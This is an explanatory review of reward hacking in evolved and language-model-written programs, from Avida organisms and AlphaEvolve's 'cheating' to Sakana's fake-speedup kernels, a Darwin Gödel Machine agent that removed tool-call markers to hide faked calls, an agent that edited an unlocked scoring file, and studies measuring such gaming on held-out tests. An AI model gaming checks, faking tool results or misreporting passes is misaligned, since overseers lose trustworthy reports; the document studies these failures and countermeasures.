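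Lehman and colleagues say that the circuit worked only in the laboratory's temperature conditions and exploited manufacturing peculiarities of that particular chip. Thompson's measurements support its dependence on temperature and the chip, but show that performance declined fairly gradually. Another circuit from the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new region of the chip, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect behaviour there.

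Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at various temperatures and supply voltages, but was not certain that this would succeed. It would cover more conditions but still not prove that the circuit always works. The alternative is to restrict evolution to designs that obey the usual rules, which would make the logical model valid again and allow formal verification. The circuit would probably be larger, since Thompson thought a human designer would need significantly more silicon for the same task.

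Later analysis found that whenever the input goes high, the circuit's feedback loops settle into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds. This regular reset makes it very unlikely that the circuit will go wrong after a long period of normal operation. But the analysis could not establish how the circuit retained information about the length of a pulse while its cells appeared to be inactive.

### A correct program that looked too small

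The evolved networks in the food experiment were implausibly simple, which revealed the exploit. Babak Hodjat's program for the multiplexer problem, a signal-routing task, had also looked suspiciously simple, but it passed a test of every possible input.

A multiplexer has u address bits and 2ᵘ data bits, and it must output the data bit that the address selects. *Asynchronous Evolution of Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2023) gives the number of possible inputs as

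$$2^{\,u+2^u}$$

and describes candidate solutions as sets of rules. In the 11-bit version, a standard test for Hodjat's system, three address bits select among eight data bits, which makes 2,048 possible inputs. A computer can try them all almost instantly.

The smallest multiplexer, with one address bit a and two data bits d₀ and d₁, can illustrate how the program saved rules by relying on the order in which the software evaluated them. If the order has no significance, a straightforward solution needs four rules, one for each combination of address and selected data bit. If the software stops at the first rule that applies, three are enough:

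1. If a = 0 and d₀ = 1, output 1.
2. If a = 1 and d₁ = 1, output 1.
3. Otherwise, output 0.

The third rule covers two cases, but it is correct only because the software has already tried the first two rules. Someone who assumed each rule had to be correct on its own would conclude the program was faulty.

Lehman and colleagues compare this with Thompson's circuit, because both solutions shifted part of the work onto the system that ran them. The two cases differ for verification, however. Hodjat's team ran the program on the actual software, so their test included the effect of rule order, and the program's behaviour depended on nothing else that could vary. The result holds for the rules and that software together, so anyone who moved the rules to a system that evaluated them in another order would have to check them again.

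Exhaustive testing becomes impractical as the problem grows. Four address bits give about a million possible inputs, and five give 137 billion. Six give more than 10²¹, which would take about 37 million years to test at a million per second. At that size, certainty would require a proof based on an accurate model of how the software orders its rules.

Hodjat's team verified a program that they did not yet understand. By contrast, Ofria had worked out exactly how the Avida organisms were evading the first test, but they evolved a different way past the second test. In 2005 Ofria told Discover that Avida offers full knowledge of everything and control over anything, "except I can't get them to stop adapting". An explanation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for verification, but it can show where to look, as it did with the food networks, and identify the conditions on which a verified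 result depends.

### Evasion without intent

*AI Deception* (2023), a survey, presents Ofria's organisms as a case in which an AI system was already "deceiving its evaluation". *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) more cautiously cites them as evidence that an evaluator can be deceived without any human planning it, and possibly without the AI being strategic. It contrasts them with the diesel emissions scandal, in which carmakers deliberately installed software that detected an emissions test and temporarily switched the car to a low-emissions mode.

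The more cautious description fits the organisms better. Avida experiments typically start with a hand-written program of about 50 instructions that can only copy itself. Random variation and a filter that deleted the organisms it caught were enough to produce the descendants' behaviour, without any concept of a test or aim of passing one. Intent is not needed to explain the food networks, the circuit or the multiplexer rules either.

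A misleading test result is no safer to rely on when nobody intended it to mislead, but the absence of intent does affect how to look for the problem. Investigators of a rigged car can search for the people who ordered the software and for their reasons, but in Avida there was no plan to discover. A discrepancy between two measurements exposed the evasion, because replication rates were rising even though every member of the population had passed a test meant to prevent this.

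## Observations from systems that evolve code with language models

Avida's organisms changed by random mutation, one instruction at a time. In AlphaEvolve and similar systems, a language model writes each change, so a single edit can redefine a data type or rewrite a logging routine. Builders and users of these systems have encountered exploits much like those of earlier decades, mostly while pursuing other goals.

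### Conditions checked at a finite number of points

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions. These flaws included evaluators that consulted cheap, unreliable language models and evaluators that checked a global condition, such as a function being positive everywhere, only at selected points.

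A small example shows why the second kind of check leaks. Suppose the evaluator should ensure that p(x) ≥ 0 for every x but looks only at multiples of some spacing h, and a candidate proposes

$$p(x) = c\,x\,(x-h), \qquad c > 0$$

At x = kh this equals ch²k(k − 1), which is never negative when k is a whole number. Halfway between the first two grid points it is −ch²/4. A finer grid makes this dip shallower, but a candidate can make it deeper again by raising c. Adding test points therefore can't show that the function is never negative between them unless something also limits how fast the function can change.

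The first problem the team attempted went wrong in a related way. The aim was to find a function f whose overlap with a shifted copy of itself stays as large as possible, whatever the shift t:

$$\text{score}(f) = \frac{\min_{0 \le t \le 1} \int f(x)\,f(x+t)\,dx}{\left(\int |f(x)|\,dx\right)^2}$$

Mathematicians already knew a function that scores about 0.37, and had proved that no function can score above 0.411. The evaluator approximated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve, which could propose any function, always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the integration method and got "impossibly high scores". The theorem is enough to dismiss a score above 0.411, but a false score of 0.40 would have been more dangerous because it would have looked like a discovery.

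Georgiev and colleagues say that next time they would allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width. For such a function, the overlap changes linearly between consecutive multiples of the step width, so the evaluator can find the exact minimum over all shifts by checking finitely many of them. The same restriction worked well on several related problems, but the team had not gone back to this one.

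Elsewhere in the study, a rigorous result required a proof as well as a numerical score. One problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. The evaluator added up the overlaps, but rounding errors usually keep the total from reaching exactly zero, so the team accepted totals below about 10⁻²⁰ and used known results to prove that an exact arrangement exists close by. AlphaEvolve thus raised the record in eleven dimensions from 592 spheres to 593.

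### Kernels that skipped the work

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that evolves GPU kernels. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) describes how the system translates an operation written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into a kernel and then evolves the kernel for speed. The evaluator compared each kernel's output with that of the original operation and timed the kernels that matched. The team reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's own for 186 of the 250 tasks in KernelBench, a public set of such operations. It reported a median speedup of 1.52 times on those 186 tasks, and speedups of 50 times or more for a few operations. The team also released more than 17,000 kernels, which it described as verified.

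That release let outsiders check the claims. Clark reports in *Import AI 401* that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found the results were bogus. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* quotes Sakana's subsequent statement that a flaw in how the evaluator handled memory had let some kernels escape the correctness check. The company apologised, said it had hardened the evaluator, and began revising its paper and results.

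*KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's maintainers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, explains how one memory exploit works. The evaluator runs the trusted reference program and then the candidate. If the candidate's output occupies the same memory that the reference just used, the right answer is already there, so a kernel that does nothing passes and runs extremely fast.

Other faults were in the tasks. Some asked for the mean of a softmax, a function that turns n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1. Their mean is 1/n whatever the input, so a kernel can return that constant and skip the calculation. A formal proof would confirm that the answer is correct, but the kernel is useless to anyone who wants a faster softmax.

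*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the company's follow-up, reports results with and without the tasks that had exploitable flaws. A revised version of the system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times over PyTorch on 200 KernelBench tasks, but only 1.49 times once the flawed tasks were excluded. Excluding them reduced the average gain by about three quarters, although some of those tasks may have contained genuine gains too. Individual exploits had produced fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

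### An agent that stopped writing the markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice and replace them with tests on a coding benchmark.

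The system starts with one agent and builds an archive of agents. In each round it picks a parent, with a probability that rises with the parent's score and falls with the number of children it already has. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The resulting child is run on the benchmark. It joins the archive if it works and can still edit code. The language model itself never changes. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

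In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the system the goal of reducing faked tool calls. When the language model's input grew very long, it sometimes wrote out a command and a plausible result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool, then reported that all tests had passed when none had run. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code write special markers into the log around every real tool call. A model that imitated a call would tend to copy the markers into its own text, where a checking function could find them. An agent could earn up to one point for showing no imitation and, if it showed none, up to another for using tools in every call. The final score was the average over three tasks.

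Within 150 rounds, agent 96 scored 1.67 out of a maximum of 2.0 without gaming the measure. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use and tried several remedies, such as deleting claims about tools that had not run. Agent 114 scored 2.0 after only two modifications, but the second removed the markers from the log despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model then had no markers to copy, so the checking function found none, even though the model still pretended to have run tools.

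The edit looks harmless. It replaces the markers with a tidier data structure, and a code comment describes it as a change of format. The researchers found the exploit by inspecting the agent's changes, which the archive records for every generation. Selecting on score alone would have favoured agent 114, which had not solved the problem, over agent 96.

### Cache policies that kept everything

In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, to evolve cache eviction policies for language models. The cache holds some intermediate results for every token, or word fragment, that a model has read, and for a long prompt it can take up more space than the model. An eviction policy decides which tokens to drop. The team scored the policies by how well the model still answered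 questions about long texts.

Two of the four runs that started from the same simple policy produced policies that kept every token in the cache, although they were supposed to discard 88% of it. The team counted the tokens because both policies scored 95.6, suspiciously close to the 95.7 of a model with its whole cache.

The cause was a mutation that deleted a few characters of code. The original code kept the best k tokens by moving them to the end of the list and cutting off everything before them. Without the cut, the function returned the complete list, and the evaluator never compared its length with the budget. Once the team restored the cut, one of the two apparently outstanding policies proved ordinary, scoring 68.2, and the other very poor, scoring 27.0. An existing hand-designed method scored 69.2, and the best policy from the wider project scored 84.6.

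A longer run failed in the same way, with a worse result. At round 1,073 its best program scored 90.7 by legitimate means, using a combination of signals the team had hoped to see. By round 1,264 a program that again kept every token had replaced it, scoring 95.6. This time the mutation was in code that comments marked as off limits. Poudel and colleagues found that OpenEvolve did not enforce those comments and that its standard prompt never mentioned them to the language model. The search had dropped the legitimate program, so the researchers had to go back and recover it.

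### What AlphaEvolve's users encountered

All of these reports come from people who were building or demonstrating a system. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) instead studies people who were using one. Eleven mathematicians from universities in the United States and Europe had access to AlphaEvolve for three months and ran more than 2,300 experiments on problems they chose. The researchers, all from Google DeepMind, interviewed the mathematicians and analysed their messages and usage logs.

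They call reward hacking "a frequent failure pattern". One mathematician found that the system had created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. An evaluator that checks the length of such a list gets whatever number the candidate's code returns. Another said that the system was often "cheating" when an experiment seemed to be going well.

The mathematicians usually found these exploits by looking at the objects the programs had constructed, at pictures of them, and at the shape of the score curve, rather than by reading the evolved programs, which could exceed a thousand lines. Many launched a short exploratory run, watched what it exploited, corrected the evaluator and started again. The exploits made the system laborious to use, and one participant remarked that "it takes a lot of effort to close the loopholes", but several of the mathematicians published new results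 from this work.

### How one inflated score spreads

An exploit in a single candidate matters mainly because evolutionary search copies it. The score that the exploit inflates also determines which candidates become parents. How fast the exploit spreads depends on the selection rule. In a (1+1) search it takes over at once, since the incumbent is the only parent, and a candidate without the exploit can replace it only by beating the inflated score.

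An archive slows the process. Suppose it holds H candidates with an inflated score and N with an honest one, the inflated score is r times the honest one, and children inherit their parent's score. If the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to score, the next parent is an exploiter with probability

$$P = \frac{rH}{rH + N}$$

The table starts from one exploiter among ten honest candidates and follows the average course from there.

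| Inflated score relative to honest score, r | New candidates before exploiters make up half the archive |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 200 |
| 5 | about 27 |
| 50 | about 10 |

How quickly an exploit spreads therefore depends heavily on the size of its false advantage. Speedups have no obvious upper limit, and a fake speedup of 50 would take over an archive of legitimate kernels almost immediately. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's experiment, the maximum score was 2.0, only 1.2 times the best legitimate agent's score. An exploiting lineage would need more than a million new agents to make up half of an archive of agents that good, although it would displace weaker agents much sooner. The real system favors parents with few children, which restrains a single exploiter but not its lineage, because each new agent starts with no children.

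Language models can also spread exploits through the examples they are shown. The AI CUDA Engineer showed its models up to five earlier kernels that had passed the correctness check, ordered from slowest to fastest so that the models could infer what makes a kernel fast. An exploit that passed the check with the fastest measured time would come last, as the best example. The system could also retrieve kernels from related tasks as examples, so an exploit could spread from one task to another.

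### Countermeasures and what they achieve

The most convincing repair is to check the output directly. Poudel and colleagues now require a policy to return exactly the permitted number of tokens, with no repeats and none from outside the prompt, and they apply a looser version of the rule to policies that keep tokens in blocks. A policy that breaks the rule is invalid, whatever its score. The check runs on every candidate's output, so a policy cannot pass by keeping every token, however its code does so, but this approach enforces only the requirements that someone has thought to write down.

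Another common precaution is to prevent candidate programs from tampering with the evaluator. Google Cloud advises AlphaEvolve users to confirm that code outside the editable block is unchanged, and to reject programs that call functions giving access to the operating system or to other running code. The first check would have caught the program at round 1,264 of the cache experiment, but not the two earlier ones, whose mutations were in code that the system was allowed to edit. A protected evaluator can still receive misleading input. AlphaEvolve cannot modify its evaluation function, but the redefined list still caused one such function to give a wrong result. Copying a candidate's answer into an ordinary list before measuring it would prevent this.

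The Darwin Gödel Machine had a similar weakness. Its agents could not alter the checking function, but the function relied on markers that the agents' own code produced. Zhang and colleagues also hid the function from the agents, as Google Cloud recommends for scoring logic in general. They found that exploits were more frequent when the function was visible, but give no figures, and agent 114 appeared while it was hidden.

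Some teams add a language model as a second reviewer. The AlphaEvolve interface studied by Bäuerle and colleagues includes one that compares a planned experiment with a list of known exploits before the search begins. It was good at spotting common exploits, but new ones still often appeared during the runs. In their follow-up, Lange and colleagues had language models screen kernels before the hardware test. These reviewers judged compilation errors correctly 82% of the time, memory errors 80% and numerical errors 73%, on small sets where half the kernels were faulty, so guessing would score 50%. Screening raised the share of valid kernels reaching the hardware from 55–70% to 80–85% for the simpler type of calculation. This saves time, but it can't replace the hardware test, because the reviewers misjudge about one numerical case in four.

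Review can also take place after the search. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reviewed kernels from Sakana's archive to find trustworthy ones for a comparison on 59 problems. For each problem, the review started with the fastest kernel recorded as correct. If that kernel was judged to game the task or merely call PyTorch's own routines, the review rejected it and moved on to the next fastest.

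Testing on fresh data exposes candidates that have adapted to particular inputs. Lange and colleagues reran some evolved kernels on input sizes that the search had not used. The kernels for two simple operations lost some of their speed advantage, while those for a more complex one kept it. Google Cloud's guide also recommends validating winners on held-out data, which is especially important because the guide advises using fixed random seeds during the search. Fixed seeds make scores comparable, but they also give every candidate the same cases, which was the weakness of Ofria's first test in Avida. New inputs don't help when the evaluator is flawed. A kernel that does nothing would pass on any data if it could always find the reference answer in memory. Similarly, a kernel meant to compute the mean of a softmax could return a constant without computing the softmax, because the mean is the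 same for every input of a given size.

A physical limit can expose such a kernel without any knowledge of the exploit. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on Nvidia's H100 chip. This takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations, and the chip can perform at most about 990 trillion a second, so no kernel that does all of them can finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds. Like the theorem that capped AlphaEvolve's overlap problem at 0.411, this limit exposes impossible results but misses false ones that are plausible. The maintainers report that new exploits emerge after they patch known ones, and are often harder to detect. They recommend inspecting any high-scoring kernel by hand, even after every automated check.

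### Why these reports give neither a rate nor a cause

The closest these reports come to a rate of exploits is two of four cache runs, all with the same faulty evaluator and starting program. Bäuerle and colleagues logged every experiment but don't report how many ended in an exploit. The fall from 3.13 to 1.49 shows how much exploitable tasks inflated an average on one benchmark, but it is little help in estimating how many kernels were at fault. Builders can also report only the exploits they caught. The cache policies attracted attention because their results were almost perfect, and a policy that kept twice its allowance might have passed for a modest improvement. Estimating a rate requires experiments that score every winning program on tests that weren't used in the search.

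It is equally hard to say whether evolution or the language model is responsible, because the evidence differs from case to case. Agent 114 needed only two modifications, so selection had little opportunity to build up the exploit gradually, and the exploit seems to come mostly from the model that wrote the edit. Any programmer, human or artificial, could have dropped the cut from the cache policies by accident, but selection then ranked the buggy program best in the run. AlphaEvolve's irregular functions appeared every time the team let the search run long enough, which suggests that sustained pressure from the score produced them.

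KernelBench's maintainers list the same exploits for language models in general, and people use the benchmark with many methods besides evolution. None of the teams ran a control that gave the same model the same evaluator and number of attempts without letting the scores decide which earlier programs it saw.

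## Controlled experiments that score evolved programs on unseen tests

In 2026, several teams used held-out tests to measure how much a search's score overstates the quality of what it produces. Their results include the rates that case reports could not provide.

### Three models, 22 tasks and a hidden configuration

Gallego's experiment on evolved GPU kernels is the most detailed of these. It covers ten tasks from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography, where every answer must match the reference exactly. Three language models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, each worked on the tasks in a (1+1) loop of 10 to 15 rounds. The loop scored every kernel on three configurations, such as three problem sizes.

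Gallego ran only the final kernel on the hidden fourth configuration, which might have a new size, a different number system or differently distributed data. The task descriptions required kernels to work for any configuration, and no prompt suggested gaming the score.

Gallego counted a run as a win if the final kernel was at least 1.05 times as fast as the starting kernel on the measured configurations. Of 65 completed runs, 53 were wins. A win transferred if the kernel was also correct and at least 1.05 times as fast on the hidden configuration. Of the 53 wins, 37 transferred and 16 (30%) did not. The table gives one example of each kind of failure, with speeds relative to the starting kernel.

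| What happened | Wins | Example | Measured speed | Hidden speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel tuned only for the measured case | 9 | Sumcheck, Opus 4.7 | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| Error in code that the search never ran | 2 | Lookup proof, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5× | Wrong answers |
| Method suited only to the measured data | 3 | Bucket sums, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| No room to improve on the hidden case | 2 | Number transform, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.40× | 1.01× |
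| Special code for a hidden case that the task description revealed (counted as a transfer) | 4 | Keccak hash, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4× | 15.7× |

The sumcheck kernel performs one step of a cryptographic proof, in which it multiplies together entries from d tables of numbers. In every measured configuration, d was 2. In the fourth round, Opus 4.7 added a branch for d = 2, which it called "the benchmark case" in its notes, and optimized that branch by hand. Any other value of d went to an untuned general routine. The hidden configuration had d = 3, so the kernel used the general routine and ran a little slower than the kernel the search had started from. The task description had forbidden hard-coding configuration values. The kernel did not break this rule, because it read d at run time before branching on it.

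Gemini's lookup-proof kernel failed more seriously. The kernel had to support two number systems, but the search used only one. In Gemini's code for the other, a constant of about nine billion was too large by 5. That code never ran during the search, so the error had no effect until the hidden test, where the kernel gave wrong answers. GPT-5.5 wrote the same constant correctly, and its kernel was 46 times as fast on the measured cases and 27 times as fast on the hidden one.

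In the bucket task, a kernel adds points into numbered buckets. The measured data spread the points evenly, and Gemini's kernel gave each bucket a single worker. The hidden data put about 38% of the points into one bucket, so one worker had to handle them one after another while the others waited. The kernel relied on an even spread of points, which the search had never varied, though no line of its code refers to the test.

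The two benign failures don't count against the search. On the hidden size of the number transform, both the old and new kernels were already moving data to and from memory as fast as the chip could, so a real improvement couldn't have shown up. Leaving these two out, 14 of the 53 wins (26%) failed for a reason to do with the kernel itself.

Most of those failures are also mild. Human programmers often write a fast path for the common case and a slow, correct path for everything else, and many would have written the sumcheck kernel the same way. All nine kernels tuned for the measured case gave correct answers on the hidden one, and only two of all 53 wins gave wrong answers there. The measured score was therefore a fairly good guide to correctness, at least on one further configuration per task, but a poor guide to speed in general. Requiring a formal proof of correctness would have caught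 the two wrong kernels but not the nine slow ones, unless the specification also set a minimum speed.

### Removing the leak

Three of the cryptographic task descriptions named the hidden configuration by mistake. The description for the Keccak hash function, for instance, listed the exact settings of the hidden variant, and Gemini's kernel contained a branch for those settings. Four winning kernels had such dedicated code. All four passed the hidden test, and Gallego counted them among the 37 transfers, although their speed on that test came partly from the disclosed configurations.

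To see how much the leak mattered, Gallego ran the three tasks again with all three models, once with the original description and once with the hidden settings removed. With the original description, four of the nine new winners had a dedicated branch for the hidden case. All four branches disappeared when the settings were removed. The number of kernels that passed the hidden test hardly changed, at seven of nine with the leak and eight of nine without it.

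Most of the special branches had therefore been unnecessary, because a general kernel did just as well. The exception was GPT-5.5's kernel for a transform used in post-quantum encryption, where the hidden case needed different arithmetic. On that case, the kernel produced with the leak ran 2.31 times as fast as the starting kernel, while the one produced without it ran 0.68 times as fast. Each result comes from a single run, so chance may explain part of the difference.

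A model can also prepare for a test setting that is kept secret. In one run without the leak, GPT-5.5 still wrote code for the hidden setting, a digest length of 32 bytes, because that length is standard in published cryptography. It tuned the code for every length it covered, and the kernel transferred well. Gallego concludes that a hidden test should not come from a short public list that a model can guess. Two of the hidden grid sizes, 192 and 1,536, exposed size-specific kernels only because the models had prepared for powers of two.

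### The wins that transferred

More than two thirds of the wins held up on the hidden configuration, and some of the changes in configuration were large. For one kernel that performs a calculation on an elliptic curve, the hidden test used a different curve. Opus 4.7's version was 2.70 times as fast on the measured curve and 2.71 times as fast on the new one, because it read everything about the curve from its inputs. Excluding the four kernels that benefited from the leak, 19 of the cryptographic wins held up, and nine of these sped up at least as much on the hidden case as on the measured ones.

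A kernel can lose most of its speedup and still count as a successful transfer. Opus 4.7's kernel for the bucket task fell from 8.36 to 1.18 times the starting speed, which was enough to clear the threshold. Results also differed between models on the same task. On sumcheck, the kernels from Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell below the starting speed on the hidden case, while GPT-5.5's ran at 4.28 times that speed. All three had the same evaluator and selection rule, so those alone do not determine whether a kernel generalizes.

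The experiment used one chip, Apple's M1 Pro, and one run for each combination of task and model. If the 53 wins were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the 30% failure rate would run from about 20% to 44%. Because the models shared tasks, the wins are not quite independent, and the true uncertainty is probably larger. Gallego repeated three of Opus 4.7's runs. One again produced a kernel that transferred. The sumcheck run again ended with a kernel at 0.89 times its starting speed on the hidden case, but the slowdown came from neglected arithmetic for the hidden number system, and the kernel had no branch for d = 2. The third run, whose original kernel had failed to transfer, produced no win.

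A language model sorted the failures into types, and Gallego reviewed its decisions. A second model, which hadn't seen the first one's answers, agreed with them in 15 of 21 cases. The counts for each type are therefore less certain than the total of 16, which comes directly from timings and correctness checks.

### A perfect score for insecure code

In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) evolved harnesses for an agent that writes code, keeping its language model fixed. A harness is the set of prompts, tools and control code that turns a language model into an agent, so it is closer to a complete agent than a GPU kernel is. The agent's code had to pass functional tests and withstand a known attack that the agent never saw while it was working.

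In one benchmark, SecRepoBench, the agent fills in missing parts of real C and C++ projects. The search used 30 tasks. Two other sets of 30 tasks, one with the same families of crashes and one with families absent from the search, did not influence the evolution or the choice of a final harness.

One variant of the search was scored as producing code that worked and resisted attack on all 30 of its tasks, whereas the original harness had managed both on only 46.7% of them. The researchers then inspected the winning agent's code and found that it was not secure, despite the perfect score.

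The search kept any new harness whose functional pass rate had not fallen, regardless of its effect on security. The language model that edited the harness could also read the grader's raw error messages. Yu and colleagues blame the use of the same tasks for both improving and accepting harnesses. That explanation is incomplete, since their main method also accepts harnesses by their scores on the search tasks. The failed variant differed from a sounder one in both its acceptance rule and its feedback, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

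The agent did not get its perfect score by editing the scoring files, because the researchers had locked them, restored them after every edit and run each evaluation in an isolated container. When they removed these protections in a separate test, the agent edited the scoring file, and the run again reported 100% on every measure.

### How much security survived on new tasks

The team also ran the Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves coding agents by benchmark score, using a single score that combined functionality and security. The table compares this system with the original harness and the team's own method. Figures are percentages of tasks, averaged over three runs.

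| Harness | Measure | Search tasks | Unseen, familiar crashes | Unseen, new crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Secure | 56.7 | 66.7 | 46.7 |
| Original | Working and secure | 46.7 | 50.0 | 36.7 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Secure | 76.7 | 66.7 | 46.7 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Working and secure | 60.0 | 53.3 | 33.3 |
| Harmony Harness | Secure | 93.3 | 93.3 | 66.7 |
| Harmony Harness | Working and secure | 76.7 | 86.7 | 66.7 |

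The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 20 percentage points in security on its search tasks and none on either unseen set. One of the agents it produced assumed that every task contained the same kind of memory error, reached through the same text-decoding code. Another carried a list of repairs that all presupposed a different memory error. The gain did not transfer because these assumptions were right often enough on the search tasks to survive selection but were useless elsewhere.

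Harmony Harness gained 36.6 points of security on the search tasks and kept 20.0 of them on the unfamiliar crashes, or 55%. It selects harnesses under several different weightings of the two goals. For each weighting, the search tries to minimise

$$g(H) = \max_j \; \lambda_j \, \lvert z_j - f_j(H) \rvert$$

where f_j is the harness's pass rate on goal j, z_j is the best rate any harness has reached on that goal, and λ_j is the weight. Suppose the best rates so far are 80% for functionality and 90% for security, and a harness reaches 78% and 60%. With equal weights, its score depends only on the 30-point shortfall in security, so two more points of functionality earn it nothing. A weighted average would have rewarded them.

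In the team's comparisons, the good results on unseen tasks came mainly from separating general code from benchmark-specific code and from planning a workflow for each task, not from this formula. A method that rewrote the whole harness as one block scored 40.0% and 30.0% on the two unseen sets for code that was both working and secure, which is worse than not evolving at all. To keep the two kinds of code separate, a language model decided before each edit whether the agent could discover the relevant fact while working. If it could, the general code had to look the fact up instead of stating it. Another type of edit searched for facts that had still ended up in the general code and moved or replaced them. This separation raised the two results to 60.0% and 56.7%, and adding a planner that chose a workflow for each task raised them to 86.7% and 66.7%.

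The sets are small, so a single task changes a score by 3.3 points. On a second benchmark, BaxBench, the Darwin Gödel Machine kept 34% of its security gain on unfamiliar tasks, or about one task out of three gained. The retention percentages are therefore much less precise than they look. Harmony Harness has stronger support from a test that moved harnesses between the benchmarks without further evolution. The share of code that was both working and secure rose from 42.9% to 57.1% on BaxBench and from 46.7% to 70.0% on SecRepoBench.

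### Selecting on hidden scores

Hiding the selection score from the agent under test is another way to protect a search from overfitting. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* when they evolved an agent that improves other programs. The agent saw a public score within each task, but the outer search kept a new version of the agent only if its solutions did better on private data.

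In eight days, the search tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The final agent matched or beat the company's production agent, which people had spent two years developing, on four benchmarks that the search had not used to select agents. One of them, weather forecasting, resembled none of the selection tasks. The evidence of generalization comes from these four benchmarks. The search had used the private scores to select agents, so those scores were no longer held-out tests.

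Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking on kernel-writing tasks, another field the search had not used. The rate was 55% for the original agent, 39% for the production agent and 32% for an evolved agent. They say the search never explicitly optimized for this decline. It did penalize gaming indirectly, though, because an agent that inflates its public score and returns a poor solution will do badly on private data. The result shows that evolution can make gaming less common, but it comes from one run, and nearly a third of the evolved agent's solutions still involved gaming.

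*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the same skill, offers wider support. Huang and colleagues asked nine language models to improve a simple agent harness using 160 visible tasks, then scored each final version once on 448 unseen tasks. All nine raised the overall score on the unseen tasks, by 6.2 to 16.6 points from a base of 29.7. The best version scored within about a point of a harness built by people. Most of the gain was in web search, and two of the nine did slightly worse than the original on office tasks. Huang and colleagues had chosen tasks that respond to better harnesses and matched the two sets for difficulty, so gains were more likely to transfer than in a less carefully prepared setting. They also found that models tended to make good changes early and harmful ones in later rounds.

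### Longer searches and larger programs

More search can make agents more likely to improve their scores on public tasks without improving on unseen ones. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, covers thousands of runs by three language models in five agent configurations. The agents could test their code on public tasks, and the researchers scored it on a separate set. On KernelBench, 73.8% of optimizations improved the public score without improving the separate one. The figure was 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a collection of contest problems that reward ever better solutions. The rate rose from 26.4% to 57.8% as the agents went from 10 steps to 100.

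The study counts all of these cases as reward hacking, including ordinary overfitting and genuine improvements that had no room to show on the separate tasks. Its 73.8% is therefore not directly comparable with Gallego's 30%. The study also tested asking agents to criticise their own work, either at random moments or after a suspicious jump in the score. This reduced the reward hacking rate on KernelBench by 17 to 19 points in some settings, but it had no consistent effect on ALE-Bench and sometimes made matters worse.

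Program size matters too. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 jobs, ranging in size from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature alone, and the hidden tests combined features in ways the specification required. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

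Zhao and colleagues also compared search methods, which helps separate the effect of selection from that of the language model. One method builds on the best-scoring version at each step, much like a (1+1) loop. Another always revises the latest version and submits the last one, whatever its score. With one agent, Claude Code, the gap was between 43 and 48 points under every method tested. Another agent, Codex, had its largest gap when the search kept the best version, while a third, OpenCode, had its largest under a branching search. A large gap therefore did not require selecting by score. But even without selection, the agents could read the results of the visible tests and write code to satisfy them.

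### Gaming passed from one agent to another

A language model that learns from earlier programs, as in the AI CUDA Engineer, may copy exploits they contain. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) measured how readily this happens. Their source agents had learned through reinforcement learning, not evolution, to make a common testing tool report success for programs that did not work.

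Other models received between three and ten of a source agent's passing programs as examples, then had to solve different problems. A result counted as gaming only if it contained a known exploit, passed the lenient evaluator and failed a strict one that compared the answers directly. With ten examples from one source, Claude Opus 4.7 produced such programs 84.9% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 76.5%. The rate was 17.4% for Claude Opus 5, 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and near zero for most of the smaller open models. A second source had far less influence, with no rate above 28%. Its exploit had no obvious purpose in the code, while the first source's looked like normal test set-up.

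GPT-5.5 had a low exploit rate on its first attempt. But when its first program failed and it received the error report, GPT-5.5 produced an exploit in up to 24.9% of these cases if it had been given examples from the more influential source.

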